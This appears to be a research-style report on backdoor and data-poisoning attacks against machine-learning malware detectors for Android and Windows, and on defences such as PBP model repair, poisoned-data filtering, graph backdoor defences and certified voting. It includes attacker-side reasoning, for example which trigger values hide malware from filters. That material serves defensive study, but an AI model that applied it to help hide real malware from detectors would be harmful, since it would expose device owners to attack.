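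A backdoor becomes more useful as the number of malicious apps grows. At ten queries each, disguising 1,000 apps would take 10,000 queries. A working backdoor requires none, and Tian and colleagues' most realistic Android attack needed only 100 poisoned apps. A company may also keep its detector private, so that an attacker can't query it. The attacker could then alter the malware to fool another detector and hope that the changes also fool the private one. Apps that BagAmmo altered to fool MaMaDroid got fewer detections on VirusTotal, though some engines still flagged them.

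An attacker can also reuse a disguise without a backdoor. Tian and colleagues tested a set of features that hid most malware even without poisoning, and an attacker who has such a set gains little from a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful against a detector that resists these general disguises, as RGDroid might.

Retraining can defeat both attacks. Li, Cheng and colleagues collected 100 altered apps that had fooled their detectors, retrained the detectors on some of them and tested the detectors on the rest. Retraining became effective once it included more than 40 of these apps. BagAmmo succeeded every time against detectors trained on apps from successive periods, but the researchers made new changes to the apps for each detector, so this doesn't show that apps altered to fool an older detector would also fool a newer one. A backdoor might survive ordinary updates, but once a developer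 correctly labels enough malware containing the trigger, a retrained detector will start to associate the trigger with malware.

Evasion and backdoors also leave different traces. During an evasion attack, the detector's operator might notice many similar versions of one app arriving in a short time, especially from the same account. A backdoor's poisoned benign apps can look like ordinary submissions, but they stay in the archive, where an investigator could find them later. If all the attacker's malware shares one trigger, finding that trigger could expose every app at once. Evasion carries less of this risk because it changes each app differently. A backdoor therefore makes most sense for an attacker who has many apps to hide and can't easily query the detector.

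Some malware avoids app detectors. In February 2026, the antivirus company Kaspersky reported that it had found malware called Keenadu on a little over 13,000 devices. On some of them, it came preinstalled in the firmware, the system software that a device has when it is sold. A detector that examines apps before installation doesn't check such malware, because the owner never installs it, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the detector's training data.

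## Detecting and removing backdoors

The options for detecting or removing a backdoor depend on what someone has access to. A company that bought or downloaded a detector may have only the finished model. A company that trained its own also has the training data, and someone who uses a detector as an online service can only check the apps they send to it. In the best published results, defences lowered attack success from more than 90% to a few per cent. But researchers tested the malware defences on detectors that take fixed lists of features, and the newest GNN defences on networks of papers and photos, so it is unclear how well either kind would work on call graphs.

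### Repairing a finished model

Neural Cleanse and MNTD are meant to show whether a model has a backdoor, and both mostly failed on malware detectors. PBP, by Nguyen and colleagues, is meant to repair a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. The defender needs a small set of apps known to be clean, but doesn't need to know the trigger or have the full training data.

Nguyen and colleagues planted Severi's combined trigger in a network trained on Windows files, then identified the neurons whose removal weakened the backdoor most. When they added the trigger to malware, the outputs of these neurons changed substantially, and the change grew from layer to layer. The outputs changed much less in an untampered network, and the method relies on this difference.

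Poisoned training data can also leave a trace inside the model. Many networks use batch normalisation, which keeps a running average and variance of the values in each layer during training. Suppose a neuron's values have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on ordinary apps, but an average of 3 on apps with the trigger. If 0.5% of the training apps have the trigger, the recorded average rises only to 0.11, but the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

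In the first phase of PBP, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the clean apps, using

loss = classification loss + α · alignment loss

The alignment loss measures how much the averages and variances in each layer of the new network differ from those in the suspect network. The new network therefore learns to classify apps while imitating the suspect network's internal activity. The defender marks the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest gradients as probable backdoor neurons, then discards the new network.

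In the second phase, the defender adds random noise to the suspect network's weights and fine-tunes it on the clean apps. In every other step, the defender reverses the weight updates for the marked neurons, which makes those neurons worse at the task. The noise and the reversed updates are meant to stop the network from returning to its backdoored state.

PBP chooses neurons by a heuristic. The published formula for the alignment loss compares the two networks on the same clean apps, none of which have the trigger, and the marked neurons may include some that the detector needs to classify ordinary apps. The case for PBP therefore depends mostly on its results, which the next table shows for a defender whose clean data is 10% of the size of the training set. The Android attack is the selective backdoor from *Jigsaw Puzzle*, which protects the Kuguo family.

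| Data | Poisoned | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PBP | Accuracy before and after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0%, 96.6% |
| Windows | 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 17.6% | 99.0%, 96.4% |
| Android | 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5%, 96.8% |
| Android | 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6%, 96.9% |
| Android | 2% | 99.5% | 100% | 4.7% | 98.6%, 96.6% |
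| Android | 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6%, 96.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect, even after ten passes over the clean data. This is some evidence that a backdoor would also survive the monthly updates that detectors like HYDRA receive, although those updates add new apps and the networks tested were not GNNs.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the triggers on untampered networks, a comparison missing from *Jigsaw Puzzle*. The Kuguo trigger hid only 0.01% of the family, so nearly all of its effect came from poisoning. The Windows trigger hid 70% of malware from an untampered network. PBP reduced that trigger's success rate to between 15% and 18%, well below the 70% expected from removing the backdoor alone, so it must also have made the network more likely to classify files as malicious.

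That fits the loss of accuracy, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to false alarms. About 90% of the Android apps are benign, so if all the new errors are false alarms, a loss of 1.8 points means the detector flags about 2.8% of benign apps instead of 0.8%. Further training on the clean apps recovered part of the loss and brought accuracy to between 97.5% and 98.2%, while attack success stayed below 9%.

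The paper's main result is that repairing the detector with only 1% of the training data, or about 1,000 clean apps, cut attack success from 100% to almost zero. This holds only for the Android attack, where success fell to between 0.7% and 4%. Accuracy fell to between 91.3% and 95.7%. A detector that labeled every app benign would score 90.1% on this data. At 91.3% accuracy, the repaired detector would flag almost one benign app in eleven, which would make it useless in practice.

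The clean apps also have to include enough malware, from enough families. When the malware came from only three families, the backdoor still succeeded every time, but with about 30 families its success rate was 0.6%. The success rate was 49% with one malicious app for every 100 benign ones, and 0.1% with four for every 100. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender can ensure these apps are clean, and they leave the effect of poisoned apps among them to future work. A defender who collects them from the same archives as the attacker's apps can't assume this.

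In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) consider the need for clean data a serious obstacle, because experts have to analyse the files to verify them. They tested another repair method, selective amnesia, on a detector of botnet traffic. This method trains a network on random labels so that it forgets its task, then retrains it on the task with clean data. It didn't stop the attack with clean data equal to 1% of the training set, but with 5% it lowered the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%.

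Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on fully connected networks with 22 to 120 million parameters, a convolutional network and two standard image classifiers, but not on a GNN. In a GNN, the trace in the batch normalisation records might be much fainter. If 1% of the training apps contain a five-function trigger and each app has 27,000 functions, only about one function in 540,000 belongs to a trigger. The variance of the neuron in the example above would then rise by less than 0.2%. But in the layers after the readout, which process one vector per app, the trace could be as strong as in the tested networks.

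No later work on attacks or defences from 2025 or 2026 seems to have retested PBP. There is general reason for caution about such repairs, since *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites studies in which repaired models quickly regained their backdoors or someone reactivated a suppressed one. A detector that keeps training on outside apps would give an attacker many chances to reactivate a backdoor.

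### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for the poisoned apps and retrain without them. Activation Clustering and Deep k-NN did poorly at this on Android data. In clean-label poisoning, all the poisoned files are in the benign class, and an effective trigger usually has to use features that matter to the detector. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues therefore cluster the data by its most important features, score the clusters repeatedly and isolate the suspicious ones. They report reducing attack success by up to 90% on Windows malware and network traffic, with up to 5% of the data poisoned and no separate clean data.

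The trigger strongly affects how easily a defender can find the poisoned samples. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger's features the same and changed only their values. They poisoned 1% of a set of Windows files, choosing either random benign files or benign files that resembled malware, and searched for the poisoned files with an isolation forest.

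| Trigger values | Malware hidden, random files | Poison found | Malware hidden, malware-like files | Poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 78% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Severi's combined trigger | 47% | 0.1% | 87% | 0% |
| Unusually high values | 46% | 26% | 94% | 6% |
| Values typical of benign files | 6% | 0% | 43% | 0% |

An attacker who chooses the files more carefully avoids the sharp trade-off between stealth and success in Severi's original tests. In the second row, the filter found none of the poison and the attack hid 87% of malware. Utomo and colleagues worked only in the feature space and used decision trees, so a filter might do better or worse on call graphs.

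### Finding triggers inside a graph

The two newest GNN defences also search the training data, but they are designed for node classification. In this setting, the attacker attaches a trigger to some nodes of a large graph, and those nodes carry the label the attacker wants. An earlier defence, RIGBD, removes edges at random and measures how much each node's prediction varies. A poisoned node gets the attacker's label because of its link to the trigger, so removing that link should change the prediction a lot.

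RIGBD fails if the trigger adds no links. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it against SPEAR, an attack that changes only the features of the target nodes. SPEAR still succeeded on 62% of nodes in Cora, a network of scientific papers, and on 90% to almost 100% in three other networks.

Pan and colleagues designed CoGBD to catch both kinds of trigger. It checks how well a node's features match the combined features of its neighbours. An attached trigger changes the neighbourhood and a feature trigger changes the node, so either should make the match worse. In OGB-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers, the average similarity was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for SPEAR's targets. The difference was much smaller in Flickr, a network of photos, where the averages were 0.32 and 0.31.

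Instead of using this similarity directly, the defender trains a network to reconstruct each node's features, x, and the combined features of its neighbours, m. With x̂ and m̂ as the reconstructions, each node's error is

error = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖²

The last term measures how badly the node matches its neighbourhood. Most nodes are clean, so the network learns their patterns and makes larger errors on poisoned ones. The defender flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, cuts the links of suspected trigger nodes, and trains the final GNN to be less confident in the labels of suspected targets. The defender weights this training according to the errors, to limit the damage from clean nodes flagged by mistake.

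PRAETORIAN, which Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, starts from what an attacker needs. A trigger has to outweigh the genuine evidence about a node, so it must contain either many nodes or a few very influential ones. The defender computes a score for each case:

- **Influence on the rest of the graph:** The defender blanks out a node's features and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change.
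- **Links inside the trigger:** The defender hides a node's features and has a network reconstruct them from its surroundings. A low error is suspicious, because the nodes in a trigger tend to form a pattern that the network can easily memorise.

The defender combines the scores, ranks the labelled nodes and looks for a large gap near the top of the ranking. They remove the nodes above the gap and the triggers attached to them, then train a new GNN that also learns not to give those nodes the attacker's label. This extra training is essential because some triggers imitate the target class so well that even a GNN trained on clean data may respond to them. When Yang, Tang and colleagues only removed the nodes and retrained normally, the attacks still succeeded 66% of the time on average.

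CoGBD treats a large reconstruction error as suspicious, while PRAETORIAN treats a small one as suspicious. Both can work because trigger nodes may be easy to predict from one another without resembling their neighbours. Someone adapting these methods to malware therefore can't assume in advance which kind of error would reveal a trigger.

The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded after each defence, averaged over the same four networks. UGBA makes its trigger nodes resemble their targets, and DPGBA makes its trigger nodes resemble ordinary data.

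| Attack | RIGBD, tested by Pan and colleagues | RIGBD, tested by Yang, Tang and colleagues | CoGBD | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 3% | 69% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| UGBA | 6% | 47% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| DPGBA | 6% | 80% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |
| SPEAR | 87% | not reported | 1.8% | not reported |

The two studies got very different results for RIGBD. Pan and colleagues poisoned four times as many nodes in the two smaller networks, which may have made them easier to find. But in OGB-arxiv the number of poisoned nodes was the same in both studies, and GTA's success rate after RIGBD was still 0% in one and 95% in the other, so implementation and tuning probably matter a great deal. The near-zero results for CoGBD and PRAETORIAN come from the researchers who designed them, and these defenses may do worse when another team repeats the tests.

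Neither defence reduces accuracy much. CoGBD lost at most one percentage point compared with an undefended GNN, and PRAETORIAN lost 0.6 points on average compared with a GNN trained on clean data. When Yang, Tang and colleagues ran PRAETORIAN on unpoisoned networks, it flagged an average of 0 to 3.2 nodes per network.

PRAETORIAN was tested against nine attacks, five of them designed to evade it. In the hardest clean-label case, the attacker used single-node triggers on only ten nodes. PRAETORIAN found about a quarter of the triggers, and the attack success rate fell from 54% to 18%. An attacker could keep the success rate above 80% by adding many noisy trigger nodes, but this visibly changed the graph.

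To use either method on apps, researchers would have to change what it measures, because the label belongs to the whole app. A function's influence would be the change in the app's score when the defender blanks out that function. In a graph of 27,000 functions, blanking out one rarely changes the score much, so the defender would probably have to test groups of connected functions. The method would also need more computation, because a training set of 10,000 such apps contains 270 million functions, about 1,600 times as many nodes as OGB-arxiv.

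Normal call graphs could also cause false alarms. A function often calls Android functions with very different features, so a poor match with its neighbours is not suspicious in itself. The same advertising or graphics library may also appear in thousands of apps, which makes its functions as easy to reconstruct as a trigger. A defender could compare each function with similar functions in other apps instead of with its neighbours. CoGBD's fixed 3% threshold would also need to change, because 3% of a graph with 27,000 functions is 810 functions, far more than a typical trigger contains.

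### Limiting the damage by voting

A cleverer attacker may defeat any of these defences. Certified defences instead give a mathematical guarantee that holds for every attack up to a certain size. In deep partition aggregation, the best-known certified defence against poisoning, the developer divides the training apps into separate groups, trains one detector on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. A fixed rule assigns each app to a group based only on the app itself, so one poisoned app can affect only one detector.

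Suppose a developer trains 101 detectors, and 71 of them call an app malicious while 30 call it benign. An attacker who adds k poisoned apps to the training data can change at most k votes. With 20 poisoned apps, the worst possible result is 51 to 50, and the app is still malicious. With 21 it could be 50 to 51. In general, the verdict is safe as long as

k < (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

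which here is 41 / 2 = 20.5. Modifying an existing training app counts as two changes, because the modified version may end up in a different group.

This calculation assumes that the app being judged stays the same, but a backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to it. Some triggers work even on untampered detectors, so many votes could change without any poison. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) therefore adds a second condition. There must be a proof that each detector's answer would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a set number of the app's features. A detector without this proof abstains, and its vote counts for the attacker. If only 60 of the 71 "malicious" votes pass, the count becomes 60 to 41, and the guarantee falls from 20 poisoned apps to 9.

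On Windows files from the EMBER dataset, PECAN lowered the average success rate of Severi's attack from 66% to 2%. PECAN's guarantee covers only triggers up to a chosen size, and larger triggers usually make the proofs harder.

Voting also leaves each detector with less training data. Tian's most extreme attack used ten poisoned apps in a training set of 220,000. Even if all detectors agree, a developer needs at least 21 to guarantee that ten poisoned apps can't change a verdict, which leaves each detector with about 10,500 training apps. Against 100 poisoned apps, the developer needs 201 detectors with about 1,100 apps each. Many malware families would then be missing from most of the training groups, and the detectors would probably agree less often.

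Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues rule out certified defences for security products because these defences reduce accuracy too much and false alarms are expensive. As an example of a weak guarantee, they cite a test on the image dataset CIFAR-10 in which 250 groups protected half of the predictions against only nine added or removed images. The guarantees are stronger against an attacker who can only change labels. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a result on the same data in which 1,000 groups protected half of the predictions against 392 false labels.

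Gosch and colleagues found that the method works poorly when the training data is one large graph. When they divided the labels in Cora-ML, a network of papers, into 80 groups, accuracy fell from 79% to about 40% because each GNN had too few labels to learn from. To solve this, they fill in missing labels and links with predictions. The problem is smaller for an app detector because each app is a separate graph, so the developer can divide the apps without splitting any graph.

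*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits every training graph into several subgraphs with no edges in common, trains a separate GNN on each set of subgraphs and has the GNNs vote. The guarantee also covers whole-graph classification. But splitting a call graph could separate the call that collects private data from the call that sends it. If calls were assigned at random to ten subgraphs, two connected calls would stay together only a tenth of the time.

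### Checking only the incoming apps

A defender who can't see the model or its training data has fewer options. STRIP, which tests each incoming app for a trigger, missed most triggers in the malware tests. Voting can help here too. In GNNCert, the defender divides an incoming graph into subgraphs, runs the same GNN on each and takes the majority answer, so changing one edge affects only one vote.

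This guarantee doesn't depend on how the GNN was trained, so it would hold even for a tampered model. If a trigger changes too few subgraphs to overturn the majority, the app gets the same answer with the trigger as without it. However, the subgraphs have to contain enough of the malicious code for the GNN to recognise it. *AGNNCert* (2025) points out that GNNCert does not protect against added nodes, which a malware author would create by writing a trigger as new functions. *AGNNCert*'s own voting method is meant to cover arbitrary changes to the graph.

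### Measures outside the model

A developer can also make it harder for poisoned apps to get into the training data, or limit their effect once there. One way is to keep provenance records of who submitted each app, when, and through which store. After the false alarms of 2013, Microsoft's Batchelder and Jia wanted companies to state the source of any samples they share. With such records, a developer who discovers one poisoned app can find and remove the others from the same source.

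Provenance could also strengthen the voting defence. The general version of the guarantee by Gosch and colleagues depends on how many groups the attacker can affect. If a developer puts all apps from one account into the same group, 100 poisoned apps from that account can change only one vote. The guarantee in the example would then cover 20 dishonest accounts instead of 20 poisoned apps. An attacker could respond by opening more accounts, so the developer would have to make that difficult, for instance by accepting only accounts with a long history. Gosch and colleagues did not test this extension of the theorem.

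Waiting before adding new apps to a training set gives antivirus companies time to correct their labels. Microsoft fixed its false detections within eight hours, so a week's delay would have kept those mistakes out. But two of the attacker's files still reached a test set in August, months after the first attack. Waiting also doesn't change the labels of clean-label poison, which are correct from the start.

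Giving new apps less weight in training has a similar limitation. It would delay a backdoor made of rare features, but the model could still learn it with enough training unless the developer also penalises large model weights.

The experiments on false labels indirectly test the use of several label sources. On average, 13 engines flagged each harmless app that Lan and colleagues had altered, so requiring a few engines to agree would not have helped. A developer would get more protection by combining antivirus labels with a different kind of evidence, such as the expert reports behind *AndroTruth* or the app's behaviour in a sandbox. This is slow, but a developer who adds only 50 apps a month could do it.

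Removing dead code before extracting the call graph would destroy triggers made of functions that never run. Xi and colleagues suggested something similar but did not test it. Tian and colleagues and *Jigsaw Puzzle* later used trigger code designed to keep analysis tools from identifying it as dead.

A developer could run each app and remove the functions that didn't execute, but this would also remove malicious functions, because malware often waits for a particular date, country or command. It may be safer to classify each app twice, once with the full graph and once without the functions that never ran. If the result changes from benign to malicious without those functions, an analyst should look at the app.
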